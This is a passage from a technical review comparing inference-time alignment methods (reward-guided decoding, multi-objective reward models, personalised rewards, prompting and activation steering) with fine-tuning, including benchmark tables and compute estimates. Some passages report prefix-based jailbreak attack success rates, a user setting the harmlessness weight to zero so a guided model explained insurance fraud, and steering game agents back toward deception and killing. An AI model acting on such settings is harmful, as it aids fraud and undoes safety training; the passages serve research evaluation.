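| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 92.8 | 52.5 | 34.3 |
| GGRO | 8.75 | 94.3 | 54.0 | 26.2 |

ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Each attack was a harmful request followed by the first words of a compliant answer, and a safety classifier labeled the completed response as harmful or harmless.

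All the methods clearly improved on the unguided model, but the differences between them were small except on the attacks. Lin and Zhang used 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and 210 from MMLU-Pro, so GGRO's lead over best-of-64 is one or two questions on the first test and about three on the second. When they removed the gradient and only sampled several versions of each segment, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 26% to 38%. The gradient seems to help mainly when the base model has begun a type of response that it rarely abandons when resampled. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, GGRO's advantage over other methods mostly disappeared.

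GGRO also assumes that a reward model can reliably score unfinished text, which is disputed. Lin and Zhang defend this by citing the CARDS paper, which Zhang co-wrote and which found that rewards for self-contained segments track the reward for the whole response. But *TreeBoN* (2024) reports almost no correlation between segment and whole-response rewards in responses longer than 128 tokens when the segment was a third of the response.

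The developer of the base model used in these tests had already fine-tuned it extensively. GGRO, which Lin and Zhang published at a conference in August 2026, therefore shows that guidance can further improve such a model. The experiment does not show whether more fine-tuning with the same reward model would have improved it as much.

None of these comparisons comes near frontier scale. The largest base model is the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. No group without a method of its own to promote appears to have published an experiment comparing reward guidance with fine-tuning on a frontier model at matched computation. Outsiders would struggle to run one, because they can't train the leading closed models or see all their token probabilities. The developers could run one, so its absence is at most weak evidence of how it would turn out.

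### What guidance costs per answer

If quality is roughly equal, the choice of method may depend on speed. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, which used a base model and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each, generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds with GenARM, 7.74 with ARGS, 87.09 with CARDS and 130.53 with Transfer-Q.

Such timings depend a lot on the implementation. Lin and Zhang timed 100 responses of similar length, and their figures come to 55 seconds per response for CARDS and 127 for ARGS. CARDS was therefore more than twice as fast as ARGS in their test, though it was eleven times slower in the other. Lin and Zhang had ARGS consider 25 candidate tokens at each step instead of 10, which explains some of the difference but can't explain all of it.

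Counting arithmetic operations gives a steadier comparison. Rashid and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, PARGS with ten candidates and a reward model a twentieth of the base model's size increased the operations per token by 47%. With GPT2-large, whose reward model was about half its size, the increase was 430%. Best-of-10 adds 900% before any scoring.

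Fine-tuning has a one-off cost F. Guidance has a one-off cost R for training the reward model, then an extra cost g for every response. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper once the number of responses exceeds

$$n = \frac{F - R}{g}$$

Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO training for Tülu 3 8B, on 271,000 preference pairs, took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹² operations to write 500 tokens. Suppose first that a suitable reward model is already available, so R is zero. The reward model has 8 billion parameters, except in the first row, and scoring a response takes about as many operations as writing one.

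| Method | Extra cost, in ordinary responses | Break-even number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| PARGS, with a reward model a twentieth of the size | 0.47 | 4.7 million |
| GenARM | 1 | 2.2 million |
| Best-of-16 | 31 | 71,000 |
| QAlign with 1,024 rounds | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |

Best-of-16 requires generating 15 extra responses and scoring all 16. QAlign rewrites half a response per round on average and scores the result each time. At 100,000 responses a day, the extra computation would exceed the amount saved by not fine-tuning in less than a day for best-of-16 and in about three weeks for GenARM. Faria and Smith left training out of their plot of errors against computation. This omission favours DPO when there are few questions but makes little difference for a popular service.

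Guided generation sometimes requires training a reward model first. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and DPO also has to run a frozen reference copy. Training a reward model as big as the base model on the same data therefore takes roughly three quarters as much computation as DPO, a saving of only about a quarter. Including this training lowers GenARM's break-even point from 2.2 million responses to about 550,000.

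Weak-to-strong guidance compares much more favorably with fine-tuning, because the compute needed for fine-tuning grows with the size of the base model, while the compute needed for guidance depends on the reward model. With the same data and a 70-billion-parameter base model, DPO would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. A 7-billion-parameter reward model would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations to train and add only 10% to the compute for each response. The two methods would then use equal compute after about 20 million responses. A service with a new reward every week would have to answer nearly 3 million queries a day before fine-tuning used less compute. However, Xu and colleagues found that guidance fell short in quality at this size.

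*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes an earlier method, BoNBoN, which fine-tunes a model to imitate the output of best-of-N with a single sample. A developer could try a new reward with best-of-N while traffic is low, then fine-tune the model this way once the reward is no longer changing and the extra samples cost more than training would.

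## Experiments on changing the objective after training

Guidance is most economical when the objective keeps changing, so its value depends heavily on whether a frozen model's behaviour follows the change. Khanov and colleagues left this open, because the reward models they swapped had learned from the same data. Later groups have tested it, but "a new objective" can mean different things. A user may want a different balance between goals for which the system already has rewards, which only requires new weights on those rewards. An operator may want to add a goal for which somebody has already trained a reward model. Some requirements are so new that nobody has data on them. Most of the good results come from changing the weights on existing rewards.

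### Changing the balance between known rewards

GenARM can handle several goals at once. Xu and colleagues train one autoregressive reward model per goal and multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by those of every reward model:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

Here α_i is the weight on goal i. Suppose the base model gives two candidate tokens a probability of 0.5 each, a helpfulness model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and a harmlessness model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With β = 1, the products before rescaling and the final probabilities are as follows.

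| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Product, first token | Product, second token | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.157 | 0.46 |

With both models in use, halving the weight on helpfulness reverses which token is more likely, and the change takes effect immediately.

Reward models with equal weights can still have unequal influence. If the harmlessness model were more confident and gave the first token a probability of 0.01, that token's final probability with both weights at 1 would be only 0.04. Xu and colleagues used weights of up to 5 for harmlessness and up to 1 for helpfulness, presumably to bring the two models onto a similar scale. Someone has to find such a scale for each combination of reward models.

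The experiment used Alpaca-7B and a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GPT-4 compared the answers guided by GenARM with the unguided model's answers on 500 prompts. Xu and colleagues also tested two methods that train the base model. Rewarded soups fine-tunes one copy of the model for each goal and averages the copies' weights in whatever proportion the user wants. Multi-objective reinforcement learning combines the rewards and trains a new model for every combination. GenARM gave better trade-offs between the two goals than rewarded soups and did about as well as multi-objective reinforcement learning.

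Rewarded soups can also change the balance immediately, since averaging two sets of weights takes no training, so fast reweighting is not unique to methods that keep the base model frozen. The averaged model also runs at normal speed, whereas using GenARM with two 7-billion-parameter reward models roughly triples the computation per token for a base model of the same size. GenARM's advantage is that it requires training a reward model for each goal instead of a copy of the base model.

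Xu and colleagues also used 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide Alpaca-65B, and they report that the guidance worked along both dimensions. At that size, running two reward models adds only about a fifth to the computation. The researchers lacked the resources to train 65-billion-parameter models for comparison, so the test doesn't show how close guidance came to the results of training.

### One reward model for every balance

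Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, argue that reward models trained separately can conflict when one combines them, so that the output doesn't match the weights the user asked for. They train a single reward model that takes the weights as an input. A small adapter changes the model's parameters θ₀ to

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A$$

where s is a scaling constant, A and B are thin matrices that stay the same for all users, and W is a small matrix that depends partly on the weights α. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random set of weights and minimises the weighted sum of the losses for the separate goals. One model thus learns every balance in a single run.

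UniARM keeps the single reward model. In PARM, each goal has its own part of W. According to *UniARM*, these separate parts can interfere with one another, so that raising one goal's weight affects other goals in unintended ways. UniARM instead extracts one set of features for all goals, then scales and shifts these features by amounts that depend on the weights.

Both papers tested Alpaca-7B at eleven settings of the weights, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Two published reward models scored the answers. The papers report hypervolume and mean inner product. Hypervolume is the area that the system's results cover on a graph of one reward against the other. The mean inner product is the weighted sum of the two rewards, using the user's weights, averaged over the settings. If a system scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness when the user wants only helpfulness, and the reverse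 when the user wants only harmlessness, its hypervolume measured from zero is 5 and its mean inner product is 3.

| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Inner product, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, *UniARM* | Inner product, *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | 129.2 | 3.58 |

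Three guided systems beat rewarded soups on hypervolume, which is good evidence that a frozen model can follow a change in reward weights at least as well as averaged fine-tuned models. The differences among the guided systems are harder to interpret. GenARM's inner product more than doubled between the two papers, perhaps partly because the second limited answers to 512 tokens instead of 1,024. Both papers also made the weights sum to 1, which ruled out the harmlessness weights of up to 5 that Xu and colleagues had used, and GenARM may have performed worse without them. *UniARM* also describes taking training labels from open-source reward models. If the same models graded the answers, the comparison favored UniARM.

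Neither measure isolates responsiveness to the weights. A system that ignored the weights and always gave an answer scoring 4 on both goals would satisfy users and get a hypervolume of 16 and an inner product of 4, well above the responsive system's scores in the example.

*UniARM* gives an example in which the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.9. Under PARM, the answer's helpfulness score rose from 4.6 to 7.7 and its harmlessness score fell from −15.7 to −21.1, both in the wrong direction. UniARM returned the same answer at both settings. This is one prompt, chosen to show PARM's faults, but it suggests that a small change in the weights may have no effect on an individual answer, or the opposite of the effect the user wants, even when the average scores look good.

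Letting users choose the weight on humour seems fine, but an operator who lets them choose the weight on harmlessness also lets them set it to zero. At that setting, PARM's guided model explained how to commit insurance fraud.

### Adding a reward that somebody has already trained

GenARM can take on another goal by multiplying in one more reward model. PARM and UniARM get better results when the weights on goals change, but each uses a single reward model that learns all its goals together, so adding a goal means training that model again. UniARM represents each goal by a written description, such as a request for cheerful and amusing answers, so a user could enter a new description without retraining. But the reported tests use only helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, all of which the reward model had learned.

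Someone still has to decide how to combine modular rewards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* that a weighted sum ignores conflicts between goals. They treat each goal as a player in a game. Each player chooses how strong an incentive to apply to each token, up to its full weighted reward, and applying an incentive reduces that player's payoff. They prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium policy.

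Another of their theorems suggests that the method is closer to ordinary weighting than the argument implies. The equilibrium still maximises the weighted sum of the rewards, minus two penalties. One is the KL divergence from the base model, multiplied by the number of goals. The other discourages pushing any candidate token's probability far below its original level. The method is thus a more cautious form of weighting. This helps to preserve variety, but it seems a poor fit for harmlessness, where the aim is to push some tokens' probabilities close to zero.

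### Steering agents that play games

The clearest test of adding a goal used text-based games rather than chat. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of 134 such games in which annotators have labelled actions for deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) froze agents that had learned by reinforcement learning to collect points, then trained classifiers to recognise each kind of conduct from the text of a situation and a possible action. They trained the classifiers on some of the games and ran the tests on ten others.

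At each step, the system averages the agent's probabilities with those of the classifiers:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\mathrm{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\mathrm{classifier}}(a)$$

Averaging can still allow an action that the classifier gives zero probability, whereas GenARM's multiplication rules it out. For example, if the agent is certain about the action and α = 0.5, averaging leaves it a 50% chance.

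The comparison includes agents with an "artificial conscience", which penalises harmful actions during training. Scores for violations and power are relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
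| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

Steering clearly shifted a frozen agent's behaviour towards a goal that its training had ignored. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better than the training-time conscience, but it also lost far more points. The conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points, while steering at α = 0.5 removed slightly more of the violations and kept 53% of the points. At α = 1, the agent's own training has no influence on its choices, and it earns no more points than a random player.

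The totals put steering at a slight disadvantage, because each steered agent targeted one kind of conduct while the conscience covered broad categories. On deception alone, steering at α = 0.5 lowered the score to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. The two were about equal on killing. Targeting one kind of conduct can also make another worse, since deception or spying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games.

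Steering does have a practical advantage, because the same classifiers worked across all ten games, whereas the conscience needs a new training run for each. But when Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agents trained with a conscience towards bad conduct, deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the levels of the agents trained only for points. Anyone who controls how the agent selects its actions can therefore undo much of the effect of that training.

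### Moving a reward to another base model

A reward is more useful if it can be reused with a different base model. An ordinary reward model can score any model's output, while an autoregressive reward model needs the base model to share its tokenizer. A value function is specific to one base model, so it is the least certain of the three to work with another.

The experiments support transfer between closely related models. With 7-billion-parameter reward models guiding Alpaca-65B, *UniARM* reports hypervolumes of 112 for GenARM, 121 for PARM and 132 for UniARM. Reward models trained from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 also guided the 13-billion-parameter version. Lin and colleagues used TinyLLaMA, with 1.1 billion parameters, to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM reached a hypervolume of 82, compared with 44 for GenARM. Replacing three reward models with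 one cut the time to generate 512 tokens from 48 seconds to 39. The reduction was modest because the base model accounts for most of the computation.

These pairs all come from the same or closely related families. An operator who switches to a model with a different tokenizer would have to retrain the autoregressive reward model, but could reuse the preference data.

### Learning what one person wants

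Personalisation is the most ambitious way to change the objective after training. A reward trained on everyone's choices averages out opposite preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. With a personal reward for each user, best-of-N could pick the answer that user prefers.

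Most people interact with a system too little for it to learn much about them, as *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The usual remedy is to learn what users have in common first, then adapt to each new user from a few comparisons. Researchers disagree about how many comparisons that takes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allowed 50 per new user in its test on Reddit summaries, after training on 100 or 150 from each earlier user. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that three can be enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, its 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted users' choices correctly 59.8% of the time with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth comparison didn't improve accuracy.

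*PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for scarce comparisons by adding a shared pool of unlabelled responses, which it labels separately for each user. It had the highest average accuracy of eight methods on four benchmarks, for both familiar and new users.

A more sceptical result appeared in November 2026. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation:

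$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V\,(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here e is an existing reward model's internal representation of the answer, V holds a few directions in the representation space, w̄ is the weighting shared by all users, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the per-user deviations contribute.

The personal part of the reward, each user's learned deviation from the shared reward, had no measurable benefit on two large datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For 60 new users, a deviation learned from 5 comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than the shared reward alone, and one learned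 from 50 made them no better.

A null result like this could just mean that the method can't detect personal preferences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with opposite tastes. A personal reward predicted 91% of these users' choices, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. They also planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can evidently find strong differences, but it might still miss weak ones or ones that its linear formula can't express. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to the right preferences.

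They also found a fault in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred answers as plain text. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. With the formatting fixed, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model.

This conflicts with the optimistic papers, and the datasets may explain some of the difference. On PRISM, *P-GenRM* reports 65% to 68%, while the shared reward of Eldagla and colleagues got 63% on a different split. If a system wrote two answers and used a reward that is right 67% of the time to choose between them, the user would get the preferred one about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. A reward that uses no information about the user may do almost as well as the personal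 one. For now, the case for learning individual rewards from comparisons looks weak.

Better prediction might not lead to better answers either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that a reward model can rank fixed pairs of answers well and still fail to guide a model towards better output. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the problem is that people are poor judges of what someone else wants.

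### A requirement with no data

If nobody has compared any answers, the remaining resource is a description of the requirement in words. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, object that methods such as PARM need a trained reward model for each new objective. They derive a reward from the base model itself, by comparing its next-token probabilities with and without the description c of the goal:

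$$\hat r(v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token gets a positive reward if the goal description "use concise language" makes the model more likely to produce it. With several goals, the system totals each goal's rewards over the text so far and gives more weight to any goal whose total is lagging. With four goals, it needs six sets of probabilities from the base model for each token: one with no goal description, one for each goal's description, and one with all four descriptions.

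Luo and colleagues tested this on 945 requests, each with four preferences from a list of 107. GPT-4o scored each answer on each preference from 1 to 5, and an answer passed if it got at least 3 on all four. With Qwen3-8B, 43% of answers passed when the model hadn't seen the preferences, 70% when the preferences were in the prompt, and 75% with MATO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 34%, 66% and 73%. Adding the preferences to the prompt accounted for over 80% of the total gain with both models.

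REAR uses the same comparison to choose among complete answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, score an answer y to a question x with a stated preference p as

$$S(y) = (1-\lambda)\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, p)$$

At λ = 1, this score is the model's probability for the answer given the preference. Higher values exaggerate the effect of the preference. Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −36 without the preference and −37 with it, and another has −40 without it and −38 with it. At λ = 1, the first answer scores higher, at −37 to −38. At λ = 20, the default, the scores are −56 and 0, so the second answer scores higher because the preference made it more likely.

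Zhang and colleagues used this score both for best-of-16 and for a search that builds answers step by step. On a test of whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respects users' stated preferences, ordinary decoding scored 67.0, best-of-16 74.1 and the search 77.7. Best-of-16 with REAR also beat best-of-16 with a trained 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks. The same λ worked for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the search raised the score from 74.6 to 86.4. Using REAR with another model therefore takes no training, because the scores come from that model itself.

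The method amplifies the model's response to the preference, so it can't do much when that response is weak. With five extra turns of conversation between the preference and the question, the score for ordinary decoding fell from 67.0 to 13.3 and the score for the search fell from 77.7 to 33.4. With a hundred extra turns, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gains persisted when the preference was reworded but disappeared when it was unrelated to the task.

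MATO and REAR can take on a new requirement as soon as someone writes it down, provided that the model can already interpret it correctly. A company's new style guide probably meets that condition. "Answers that our customers find reassuring" may not, because it doesn't specify which answers reassure them. To find out, the company would have to collect preference data from customers, and PARM's two-goal experiment used 8,000 labelled examples. The company could also use that data to fine-tune the base model directly.

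### Changes that nobody planned for

None of these experiments gave a trained reward model a goal that its developers hadn't foreseen. The tests of GenARM, PARM and UniARM varied the weights on goals chosen before training. The game-playing agents were given a new goal, but the classifiers that steered them had been trained on labels for that goal. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from adapting to new users, whose preferences were not in any reward model's training data. MATO and REAR come closest to handling an unplanned change, but they have no separate reward model, and their benchmarks mostly test things that instruction-following models routinely do, such as matching a tone or avoiding a topic the user dislikes.

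A proper test would start with a finished system and have an outsider set a new requirement. It would then measure the time, data and money needed to change the system's behaviour, and compare them with what a team needs to fine-tune a small adapter on the same data.

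## Experiments with written instructions and activation steering

An operator can adjust a frozen model without a trained reward model by putting instructions or sample answers into the prompt, or by adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Both methods usually take less computation per answer than reward guidance. This section covers experiments on how far they can replace a reward model.

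### Three examples in a prompt

The case for prompting began with evidence that fine-tuning seems to change little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests and compared each token with the pretrained Llama-2-7b's predictions at that point. The chat model's token was the pretrained model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences came mostly near the start of an answer, in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and rarely in words that carried facts.

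A few tokens can still matter a great deal, since an answer that opens with "sorry" will usually continue as a refusal. But if fine-tuning mainly changes how answers begin and how they are organised, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which puts a set of rules and three sample questions and answers, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's request. One sample question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

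GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 malicious ones. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Pretrained model | Request only | With URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

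For two of the three models, a page of text did slightly better than the developer's fine-tuning. Some of the advantage may come from style, because Lin and colleagues styled their sample answers after ChatGPT's, with numbered lists and a friendly summary, and OpenAI's models were the judges. Style can't explain all of it, because human comparisons agreed with the automated ones 87.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues also warned that coding, mathematics and agents may still need fine-tuning.

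*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on more models. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's first answer and its answer to a follow-up question, each out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
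| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the two models from the original paper, URIAL again gave better first answers than the developers' fine-tuning, but on the newer, stronger models it fell well behind. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-answer score rose by 0.1 with URIAL and by 1.6 with the developer's fine-tuning. The 2023 result was therefore probably due as much to weak fine-tuning at the time as to the strength of prompting.

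The gap was widest on follow-up questions, partly because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the second answer rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, but the fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt. The written rules made almost no difference to Mistral-7B v0.2. The examples helped, though less than it first seemed. Under URIAL's decoding settings, which always take the top token and penalise repetition, the pretrained model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with all three. It also mattered that the answers matched their questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B six examples and moved each answer to the next question, its score for first answers fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

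In their fairest comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning, from 3 to 4,000 of them. With high-quality examples, the two methods were almost equal on first answers. On second answers, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted model did worse than the same model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues think the prompted model copied the style of the examples too closely.

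### Written rules for models that already follow instructions

Operators now mostly write rules for models that developers have already trained to follow instructions, as companies do with the system prompts in their products. Prompting works much better on these models than on raw pretrained ones, but it then relies on training-time alignment, so it can't really count as a replacement for it.

Models follow written instructions inconsistently. The small models in the MATO experiments met all four preferences in their prompts only about two thirds of the time, and the small model in the REAR experiments disregarded most preferences after five turns of other conversation. Larger models probably do better. An operator can also repeat a rule before every answer, which adds only a few tokens.

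Another option is to amplify the instruction. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, compare the model's next-token probabilities without the instruction, P₁, and with it, P₂. They then exaggerate the difference:

$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

MATO and REAR rely on the same comparison. SDA adds a way to set the strength for each request. The model first writes a draft, and GPT-4.1 scores it from 0 to 100. A perfect score sets *a* to 0, so only the plain instruction applies, while a score of 50 gives *a* = 0.46 and a score of 25 gives *a* = 0.91. The constant *k* sets the overall strength. If the instruction raises one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the only alternative from 0.8 to 0.6, then setting *k*·*a* = 1 raises the first token's probability to 0.64. SDA also lowers the sampling temperature wherever the instruction makes a large difference.

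Xia and Deng tested eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Helpfulness improved most, with an average gain of 64.4%, followed by honesty with 30% and harmlessness with 11.5%. A gain is the share of comparisons that SDA won minus the share it lost. The helpfulness and honesty averages exclude cases where the original model wrote gibberish, while the harmlessness average includes them. Each choice gives the higher figure, by about three points at most.

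The design of the SDA test is a bigger problem. GPT-4.1 both set the steering strength and judged the results. The test compared SDA with the model without any alignment, so it doesn't separate the effect of amplifying the instruction from the effect of having one. With MATO, the plain prompt accounted for most of the gain. SDA also made some models less harmless: Vicuna-7B's loss rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than its win rate on one set of harmful questions. The method also needs a draft, a call to GPT-4.1 and two sets of probabilities per token, although Xia and Deng describe it as adding no computational overhead.

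### How activation steering works

Despite the word "steering" in its name, SDA changes only the output probabilities. Activation steering acts earlier, inside the network. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to the list. In a small model such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, the list has 1,024 numbers. Steering adds something more to it:

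1. Collect two groups of texts that differ in one trait, such as flattering and frank answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector v.
4. While the model answers a user, add a multiple of v at that layer.

In symbols, with h for the activations,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

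If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for flattering texts and (1, 1) for frank ones, the difference v would be (2, 0). Adding αv with α = −0.5 changes the activations (2, 4) to (1, 4), which moves the model away from flattery without changing the second number. Steering adds very little arithmetic, so the model generates text at almost normal speed.

Anthropic's 2025 persona vectors method automates the collection of texts. According to Lambert, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, and it uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting the vector when the model is in use can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Engineers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and leave it out when the model goes into use. The model can then fit the training data without shifting its weights towards the trait.

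Prevention of this kind is training-time alignment, and its advantage is that the model runs without interference once training is over. Steering during use alters every answer, including those where the trait would never have appeared. Pan and colleagues note that changing activations can damage a model's existing abilities on particular tasks. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) compares activation steering with a method that fine-tunes two small copies of a model on opposite behaviours and adds the difference between their weight changes to the model. Changing the weights often controlled behaviour in a wider range of unfamiliar situations than activation steering did before general ability began to suffer. One of the behaviours was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

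### AlignEZ and two older methods

Most steering methods need examples that people have labelled. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, get theirs from the model itself. Their method, AlignEZ, has a pretrained model describe a helpful and a harmful assistant for each request and then answer in both roles. AlignEZ extracts several directions from the differences in activations between the paired answers, and edits five layers. For each direction θ, the edit is

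$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma(x \cdot \theta)\,\theta$$

where x is a layer's activations. Unlike a fixed vector, this push depends on what the model is processing at the time. To remove harmful content, AlignEZ sets α to −1 and makes σ zero for negative inputs, so the edit subtracts a harmful direction only where the activations point along it.

Adila and colleagues compared AlignEZ with two older steering methods, ITI and CAA, which used human preference data. They tested the methods on four pretrained models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and four kinds of task. They used GPT-4 to compare each steered answer with the unsteered model's. The net gain is the percentage of comparisons the steered answer won minus the percentage it lost.

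| Method | Cases with a net gain | Average net gain | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignEZ | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 7.2 | −2.2 | 19.9 |
| ITI | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3.6 | −15.5 | 17.0 |
| CAA | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | 7.4 | −11.6 | 44.2 |

AlignEZ was the most dependable, but CAA gained slightly more on average because of a few very large improvements in mathematics and coding on the bigger models. A steering vector from human data can therefore be very effective or do harm, depending on the model and the task, and the method gives an operator no way to predict which. AlignEZ may have benefited from tailoring its examples. For writing tasks, it contrasted a creative assistant with a dull one, while the other methods used general data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

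All these gains are over pretrained models, which are easy to improve. In a separate test, Adila and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by DPO on 1% of a preference dataset and then applied AlignEZ. The resulting model matched one trained by DPO on 25% of the data. This makes AlignEZ useful when preference data is very scarce, but the test doesn't show whether steering improves a model already trained on plenty of it.

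AlignEZ could also shift the balance between helpfulness and humour, or harmlessness and humour, by changing the weight on each. The weights had little effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the directions for the two overlapped. GenARM and PARM could trade these two goals against each other with trained reward models, although on a different base model.

### When vectors don't add up

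Combining vectors seems natural under the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a direction in activation space represents a concept, the distance along it represents the concept's strength, and the sum of two directions represents both concepts together. Adding a vector for politeness to a vector for brevity should then produce short, polite answers.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to the assumptions that scaling a steering vector changes only the strength of its effect and that adding two vectors combines their effects. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third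 task unrelated to either.

Increasing a steering vector's strength doesn't necessarily produce more of the same behaviour, and testing two vectors separately doesn't guarantee how the model will behave when both are applied. Ten vectors that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible settings, and testing each vector alone covers only ten of them. Varying the strengths adds even more settings.

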